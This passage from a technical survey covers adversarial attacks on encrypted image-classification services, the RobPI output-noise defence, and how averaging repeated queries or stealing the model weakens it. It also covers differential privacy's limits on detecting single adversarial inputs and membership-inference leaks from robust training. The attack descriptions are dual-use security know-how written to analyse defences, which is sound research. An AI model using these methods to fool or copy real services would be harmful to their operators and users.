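Jeong and colleagues assume that both parties follow the protocol. An attacking client might break it, and additive shares are easy to alter. Suppose the hidden verdict is 0, with the server holding 5 and the client holding −5. If the client changes its share to −4, the verdict becomes 1 and the gate opens. The client also re-encrypts its share before each new block of weighted sums, so it could alter the activations partway through the network.

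A gate therefore needs a protocol that can detect or prevent such changes. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because it can run the whole network without help from the client. The client sends one encrypted input, receives one encrypted output, and never holds a share of the verdict. However, this approach requires much more computation, and such systems typically replace comparisons with polynomial approximations, which lowers accuracy.

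Neither approach stops a client from submitting an adversarial input. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) study this attack, assuming that the server follows the protocol but the client may not. They argue that the server is a single company with a reputation to protect, while an attack needs only one of many clients to cheat. In their example, an ordinary user of a private face-recognition service searches for an alteration that makes the service recognise them as an administrator.

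### Searching through an encrypted service

The attack needs the score for each class, which the client obtains by decrypting the output. The attacker treats an image as a mixture of wave patterns and works through them in order, from broad shading to fine detail. At each step, the attacker adds a little of one pattern to the image and sends a query. If the score moves in the direction the attacker wants, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise tries subtracting the pattern. The changes start large and shrink as the patterns become finer.

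Xue and colleagues claim that this takes 3 to 8 times fewer queries than the best attacks designed for unencrypted services. Their averages for CIFAR-10 show a smaller advantage:

| Attack aiming for a chosen class | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 301.6 | 71.6% |
| SimBA-DCT | 302.4 | 74.0% |
| New attack | 201.5 | 94.2% |

When the attacks had to produce a chosen class, the new attack averaged 201.5 queries, about a third fewer than the other two, and succeeded more often. When any wrong class would do, all three attacks averaged about 100 queries. The attacks were limited to 300 queries per image for a chosen class and 100 for any wrong class. All the averages except 201.5 are close to these limits, so they may largely reflect the limits rather than how many queries each attack needed. A comparison at equal success rates could show a larger advantage for the new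 attack. In 2022, Xue and colleagues claimed 2.5 to 3 times fewer queries based on the same table of results.

The alterations were also fairly large, with an average Euclidean change of 4.87. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 22 of 256 levels.

Private inference slows queries, but the delay does little to protect a classifier. According to the 2022 paper, an encrypted query takes about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one. At 8.64 seconds per query, though, 201.5 queries take only 29 minutes. HopSkipJump would work against the gate because it needs only labels, and its median attack of 957 queries would take about 2.3 hours.

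### Adding noise to the answers

RobPI, the defence in the 2026 paper, adds random noise to the scores before the client receives them. The attacker decides whether to keep a change by comparing two scores, and the noise can reverse the result. If the true difference between the scores is A and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

chance of misleading the search = 1/2 − 1/2 × erf(|A| / 2σ)

Here erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows from zero. The same formula gives the chance that noise reverses the order of an honest client's top two classes, with A as the gap between their scores. With σ = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the chances are:

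| Difference between scores | Chance that noise reverses it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% |

An attacker's small steps usually change the score only slightly, so the noise makes many of their decisions little better than random guesses. Most clean CIFAR-10 images had a gap of more than 0.5 between their top two classes, so the noise would rarely change their labels.

Earlier defences added noise to the input. Xue and colleagues argue that this works poorly in networks designed for encryption, which often replace ReLU with squaring. Squaring shrinks numbers below 1, so small noise can fade before it reaches the output. RobPI adds noise to the output scores instead, and its full version also adds noise of varying strength during training. The paper also suggests noise in the last two layers, to counter the averaging attack described below, but tests noise in only one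 of them at a time. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Failed attacks, chosen wrong class | Failed attacks, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise in the input and in training | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
| Training on adversarial inputs | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| RobPI without noise in training | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| RobPI with noise in training | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

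The 91.9% is the share of attacks that failed, although the paper describes it as a reduction in the attack success rate. Attacks aimed at a chosen class succeeded 94.2% of the time without the defence and 8.1% with it, a relative reduction of about 91%. When any wrong class counted as a success, more than a third of the attacks still succeeded.

It is unclear how much RobPI lowers accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include the same network without a defence. The paper also claims that RobPI makes attackers use over ten times as many queries, but the averages in this comparison don't show that. Attacks on each defence averaged about 300 queries when aiming for a chosen class and about 200 when aiming for any wrong class.

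RobPI does not detect adversarial inputs. It treats them the same way as clean ones, computing no suspicion score and raising no alarm. The server's operator therefore never learns that an attack is taking place, and a client whose search for an adversarial input fails can start again.

### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can send the same image several times and average the answers. With n repeats, the noise shrinks by a factor of √n, and the chance of misleading the search becomes

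1/2 − 1/2 × erf(|A|√n / 2σ)

For a difference of 0.05 and σ = 0.1, noise makes 36% of decisions wrong with one query, 24% with four and 4% with 25. The server can't refuse repeated queries, because fresh encryption makes each one look new.

Xue and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a total of about 300 queries per image:

| Times each image was sent | Failed attacks, chosen wrong class |
|---|---|
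| 1 | 91.9% |
| 2 | 87.0% |
| 3 | 83.5% |
| 4 | 87.3% |
| 5 | 92.0% |

When the attacker sent each image three times, averaging raised the attack's success rate from 8.1% to 16.5%. The defence seems to recover at five repeats only because the attacker can then try 60 different images instead of 300. An attacker willing to send more queries could use both more repeats and more steps. For example, 200 steps with 25 repeats each would take 5,000 queries, or 12 hours at 8.64 seconds per query.

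One of the paper's two remedies gives the noise an average of 3 instead of 0, which raised the share of failed attacks from 83.5% to 90.7% and left clean accuracy at 74.5%. It is hard to see why this would work, because the attacker compares two scores for the same class. A constant 3 added to both cancels out, so the chance of misleading the search stays the same. The improvement must have another cause, such as a change in the spread of the noise.

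The other remedy, adding noise in the second-to-last layer, raised the share of failed attacks only to 85.8% and lowered clean accuracy to 70.8%. Averaging should work against this noise too. If only weighted sums follow that layer, zero-mean noise still averages to zero. If a squaring step follows, the average of (a + noise)² is a² + σ², which again adds only a constant. Both remedies may help when the number of queries is limited, but neither seems to stop an attacker who can average over many queries.

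### Copying an encrypted classifier

An attacker can also avoid a long search for each image by copying the classifier. In *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples*, Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) copied an image classifier built with Concrete-ML, a popular tool for machine learning on encrypted data. They queried it with 5,000 adversarial inputs, a tenth of the number of examples in its training set, and the copy lost only 7% in accuracy. They could still copy the classifier after adding a well-known defence against copying.

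An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search for an adversarial input offline, where neither encryption nor noise interferes, and send only the finished input to the real service. The input may not fool the real classifier, because the copy is imperfect. If it does, and the wrong class leads by 0.5, RobPI's noise would let the next class overtake it only about once in 5,000 tries. A hidden gate could still reject the input, but only if its detector can recognise an attack prepared without querying it.

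## Differential privacy and what it does to detection

Encryption and secret sharing hide inputs during the calculation, but the result can still reveal information about them. Suppose a hospital submits 50 scans for a batch test, and an outsider already knows 49 of them. If the verdict would be "suspicious" with one patient's scan as the 50th and "clean" with another's, the outsider can work out from the verdict whose scan it was, even if the parties encrypted every step. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits this leak by making the result partly random.

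### The guarantee

Two data sets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A random procedure A is differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours X and X′ and every set S of possible results,

P(A(X) is in S) ≤ e^epsilon × P(A(X′) is in S)

With epsilon = 0.1, no verdict is more than 1.11 times as likely with one patient's scan as with another's. If the outsider was 50% sure of a guess about the last scan, the verdict could raise that to at most 52%. With epsilon = 1, the factor is 2.7 and the maximum is 73%. With epsilon = 5, they are 148 and 99.3%. A weaker version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows rare results to break the limit.

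Differential privacy protects records from whoever reads a test's result, but it doesn't hide them from whoever runs the test, as encryption does. A differentially private test therefore needs either a trusted party to run it or an encrypted protocol that adds the randomness before revealing anything.

Further calculations on a published result cannot weaken the guarantee, but publishing more results from the same records does, because their epsilons add up under the basic composition rule. A scan used in 20 tests at epsilon = 1 has a total epsilon of 20. Including it could then change the probability of a set of results by a factor of up to 485 million, so it has practically no protection. This matters most for the trusted records, which every test reuses. A service that checks a million inputs in batches of 50 runs 20,000 tests, so it is better off building its trusted set from records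 that need no protection.

### Adding noise to the batch test

Kim and Schrab (2026), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, developed a private version of the MMD test. They began with the largest change that one record can make to the MMD. By the MMD formula, the distance between two single records with similarity k is √(2 − 2k), which is at most √2. Replacing one of n records moves the average of the set by at most 1/n of that distance. For m trusted records and a batch of n, the largest possible change is therefore

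Δ = √2 / (the smaller of m and n)

The test then works as follows:

1. Compute the MMD between the trusted set and the batch, and the MMD for each of many shuffles, as in the ordinary permutation test.
2. Add separate random noise to each of these values. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with a scale of 2Δ/epsilon.
3. Compute the p-value from the noisy values, counting the original grouping as one more shuffle.
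4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most 0.05. Publish only whether there was an alarm, because the guarantee doesn't cover the p-value.

The noise does not raise the false-positive rate, because the original and the shuffles receive the same kind of noise. On clean data, the noisy original is still equally likely to have any rank among them. With 2,000 shuffles, the false-positive rate is 100/2,001, or just under 5%. That rate would stay the same even if the developer got the size of the noise wrong, but the privacy guarantee would no longer hold.

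Kim and Schrab avoided dividing epsilon among the 2,001 values by observing that the verdict depends on only two numbers, the original MMD and the cutoff that the shuffles produce. One record can move each of them by at most Δ, which is why the noise has a factor of 2. Protecting each of the 2,001 values separately would be simpler, but for a batch of 50 at epsilon = 1, the noise would have a scale of 57, while an MMD with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 1.41.

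### A batch of 50

With 120 trusted records, a batch of 50 and epsilon = 1, Δ is 0.028 and the noise has a scale of 0.057 and a standard deviation of 0.08. A clean batch typically has an MMD of about 0.12, and so does every shuffle, so an adversarial batch's MMD has to be far enough above 0.12 to stand out from the noise.

Only 5% of Laplace noise exceeds 2.3 times its scale, which is 0.13 here. The cutoff is therefore about 0.12 + 0.13 = 0.25, and a batch with an MMD of 0.25 has an even chance of raising an alarm. For a 95% chance, it needs about 0.38. The same calculation for other sizes, which ignores ordinary variation among shuffles, gives:

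| Trusted records | Batch | Typical clean MMD | Standard deviation of noise, epsilon = 1 | MMD for an even chance of an alarm, epsilon = 1 | Same, epsilon = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 50 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| 120 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 6.7 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.71 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 66 |

Since the MMD can't exceed 1.41, the test at epsilon = 0.1 has less than an even chance of detecting a batch of 50, however strange the batch is. Detecting small alterations takes far more data. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, changing every value by 8/255 gave a squared MMD of about 0.00004 on raw pixels. At epsilon = 1, the private test would need nearly 5,000 pictures in each set for an even chance of detecting that change.

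Privacy also reverses the advice to leave comparisons of records with themselves out of the ordinary test. Leaving them out removes the offset in the MMD, but the test must then use the squared MMD, which one record can change by 4/n to 8/n. For a batch of 50, the noise on the squared MMD would have a scale of at least 0.16, while an MMD of 0.25 has a square of only 0.06. Kim and Schrab proved that this version is markedly worse when epsilon is small, and in their experiments it detected nothing at small and medium values of epsilon.

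They also proved that no private test can do much better than theirs. For sets of similar size n, a private test can reliably detect a difference only if the MMD is at least some constant times 1/(n × epsilon), on top of what sampling error requires. Privacy therefore reduces the test's power only slightly once epsilon is well above 1/√n. The constants still matter for small batches. At n = 50, 1/√n is about 0.14, but the noise is already substantial at epsilon = 1.

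### What the experiments covered

Kim and Schrab tested their method on artificial data and on two sets of 500 face photographs, one of only women and the other of women with a share of men mixed in. Each photograph had 116,412 values, and the kernel was an ordinary Gaussian on raw pixels. The test detected the difference more often than every other private test they tried. Its detection rate rose with epsilon until it matched that of the test without noise, then levelled off.

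These results show that private tests can detect large differences between groups of images. They are weaker evidence that the tests can detect attacks, because replacing a picture of a woman with one of a man changes far more than an alteration of 8/255 does. Men also made up at least 40% of the mixed set in the tests that varied epsilon or the number of pictures, whereas an attacker who scatters inputs among normal traffic would alter a much smaller share of it.

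*A Differentially Private Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2018) describes a method that compares records with a few fixed points. It reports that the false-positive rate was far too high, even with 15,000 records, if the tester ignored the added noise when setting the threshold. Including the noise in the distribution expected for clean data brought the rate back to about the intended 1% in the original experiments. But when Kim and Schrab ran one version of the method on 100-dimensional data, the false-positive rate was about 50% instead of the intended 5%.

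The 2018 experiments also compared ways of adding the noise. Detection was generally best when a trusted party added it to the final statistic. Adding it to the averages and covariances behind the statistic was worse, and having each owner protect its own summaries was worst. In a test with 2,500 face photographs, the method reliably separated people under 25 from people aged 25 to 35 at epsilon below 0.7. The method compared neural-network features instead of pixels, which suggests that a better kernel can make up for some of the noise.

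### Why a private verdict can't single out one input

Suppose a private test flags a clean batch with probability a. Now replace k of its records with adversarial ones, one at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability of an alarm by at most e^epsilon, so

probability of an alarm ≤ e^(k × epsilon) × a

With a = 0.05 and epsilon = 1, a batch with one adversarial record raises an alarm at most 13.6% of the time. This limit applies to every private test, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The same reasoning applies to the probability of no alarm, which can shrink only by the same factor, and this gives a tighter limit when k is larger. Together, they allow at most these detection rates:

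| Adversarial records in the batch | 5% false positives, epsilon = 1 | 5% false positives, epsilon = 0.1 | 0.01% false positives, epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 6.1% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 13.6% | over 99.9% |

Real tests stay well below these limits. In Kim and Schrab's test, one record in a batch of 50 can raise the original MMD by at most half the scale of the noise. If the cutoff stays the same, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to at most 8.2%.

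A larger epsilon would allow better detection but give up the privacy. To catch a lone adversarial record 95% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, epsilon must be at least 2.9. At the 0.01% false-positive rate that a service needs when attacks are rare, epsilon must be at least 9.2, and a verdict could then turn an outsider's 50% guess into 99.99% certainty. No design can avoid this, because detecting a single adversarial input requires the answer to change when that input changes, and differential privacy requires that the answer hardly change.

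The limit on detection is looser for groups of inputs, but privacy protection is also weaker for them. A patient with ten scans in a batch has ten times the epsilon of a patient with one, and the inequality applies equally to that patient and to an attacker with ten adversarial inputs. If the hospital lowers epsilon to 0.1 so that the ten scans together have an epsilon of 1, the test can detect ten adversarial inputs at most 13.6% of the time.

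Some detectors can work within these limits because their attackers send many inputs. One example is the hidden counter for private inference, which reveals only whether a client has had more than 100 refusals in 1,000 queries. One query changes the count by at most 1, so at epsilon = 1 the protocol can add noise with a scale of 1 to the count before comparing it with the threshold. The noise would almost never push an honest client over the threshold, and a client with hundreds of refusals would still exceed it. The server would learn very little about whether any particular scan was flagged.

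The same applies to detectors that store everyone's queries. At a false-positive rate of 0.2% and epsilon = 1, a private version could reject a close copy of one stored picture at most 0.5% of the time. With six close copies in the store, the limit rises to 81%. Waiting for six copies would only slightly delay detection of an attack that sends hundreds, and it resembles the random delay that Debenedetti and colleagues suggested for Blacklight. But every answer that depends on the same stored pictures adds to the total epsilon, so the operator would have to limit how long each picture stays in the store.

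### Noise that each owner adds

Owners who trust nobody can add noise to their own records before sharing them. The noise has to hide which of all possible records an owner has, so the amount depends on how much two records could differ. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. At epsilon = 1, Laplace noise for a whole picture would have a standard deviation of about 4,300 in every value. Gaussian noise, which satisfies the weaker definition, would need a standard deviation of about 270 with δ = 0.00001. Both are far larger than the changes the attack makes, which are at most 0.031 per value.

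Averaging many pictures reduces the noise, but not enough. Even if an attacker added the same pattern to every picture, the defender would have to average about 73 million pictures before the Gaussian noise shrank to the size of that pattern. Real attacks usually add a different pattern to each picture, and these patterns largely cancel when averaged.

An owner could settle for hiding the value of any one pixel instead of the whole picture. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would be enough, but that is still 45 times the size of the attack. It would also leave the whole picture much less protected, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

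Adding noise to summaries harms detection much less when each owner has many records. In the 2018 method, the average similarities lie between 0 and 1. With five fixed points and half of a total epsilon of 1 allotted to these averages, the standard formula for Gaussian noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for an owner with 10,000 records and about 0.4 for an owner with 50. The larger amount of noise would hide all but the crudest attacks.

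Owners could also run the detector themselves and report a randomised verdict. At epsilon = 1, each owner would report the opposite of the detector's verdict 27% of the time. A service could correct for this on average, but its estimate of the number of alarms among a million inputs would have a standard deviation of about 960, so 100 adversarial inputs would be too few to distinguish from the noise. The method also depends on owners being honest.

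### What a defence reveals about its training data

The records used to build a defence may need protection too. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a classifier's answers to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the classifier on its patients' records, correctly guessing that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

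Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured this leak for six ways of training classifiers to resist adversarial inputs. Three train on adversarial inputs, and the other three train with mathematical bounds on how much an attack can change the answer. Half the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the best attack on each classifier guessed correctly:

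| Data | Ordinary training | Training on adversarial inputs | Training with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 38 people | 56% | 64–69% | 64–76% |
| Pictures of clothing | 57% | 59–64% | 51–53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 67–76% | not tested on the full set |

Song and colleagues concluded that all six methods leak more than ordinary training. On the clothing pictures, however, the three classifiers trained with bounds leaked less than the ordinary one. Song and colleagues explain that these classifiers fitted their training data poorly, so there was little to leak. When they used one of these methods to train a classifier on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit, up to 78.5% of guesses were correct, compared with 71.5% for ordinary training.

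The leak occurs when a classifier is more robust on its training data than on new data. Under attack, the most exposed CIFAR-10 classifier correctly classified 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An outsider can therefore attack an image and guess that it was in the training data if the classifier still gets it right. This rule alone would make about 75% of guesses correct, almost as many as the best membership-inference attack.

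These experiments tested classifiers, but they suggest a risk for detectors that check whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. On a classifier like this one, training images would pass such a check more often than new ones, so the detector's alarms could reveal who was in the training data.

Training against larger perturbations made the leak worse. On CIFAR-10, correct guesses rose from 67% at r = 2/255 to 76% at r = 8/255. A penalty that made robustness carry over better to new images reduced correct guesses from 64% to 51% on the clothing pictures, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91% to 87%. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is unavoidable.

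A defence by Lecuyer and colleagues uses the mathematics of differential privacy to make a classifier more robust. It treats the pixels of one input as the records and adds noise inside the network, so that small changes to the input hardly change the answer. It does not protect the training data, and in tests membership inference also became more accurate against classifiers that used it.

To protect the training data, a developer could add noise to the statistics a detector stores. For example, the Mahalanobis score needs only the class means and a covariance matrix. If the developer publishes noisy versions of these once, the detector can check any number of inputs without increasing the total epsilon. With 5,000 training images in a class and 512 activations, the noise on each mean at epsilon = 1 would be about 4% of a typical activation. But the score gives most weight to activations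 that hardly vary among clean inputs, and even a little noise could exceed their natural variation. A detector that compares each input with stored training examples has no short summary to publish, so every verdict would increase the total epsilon.
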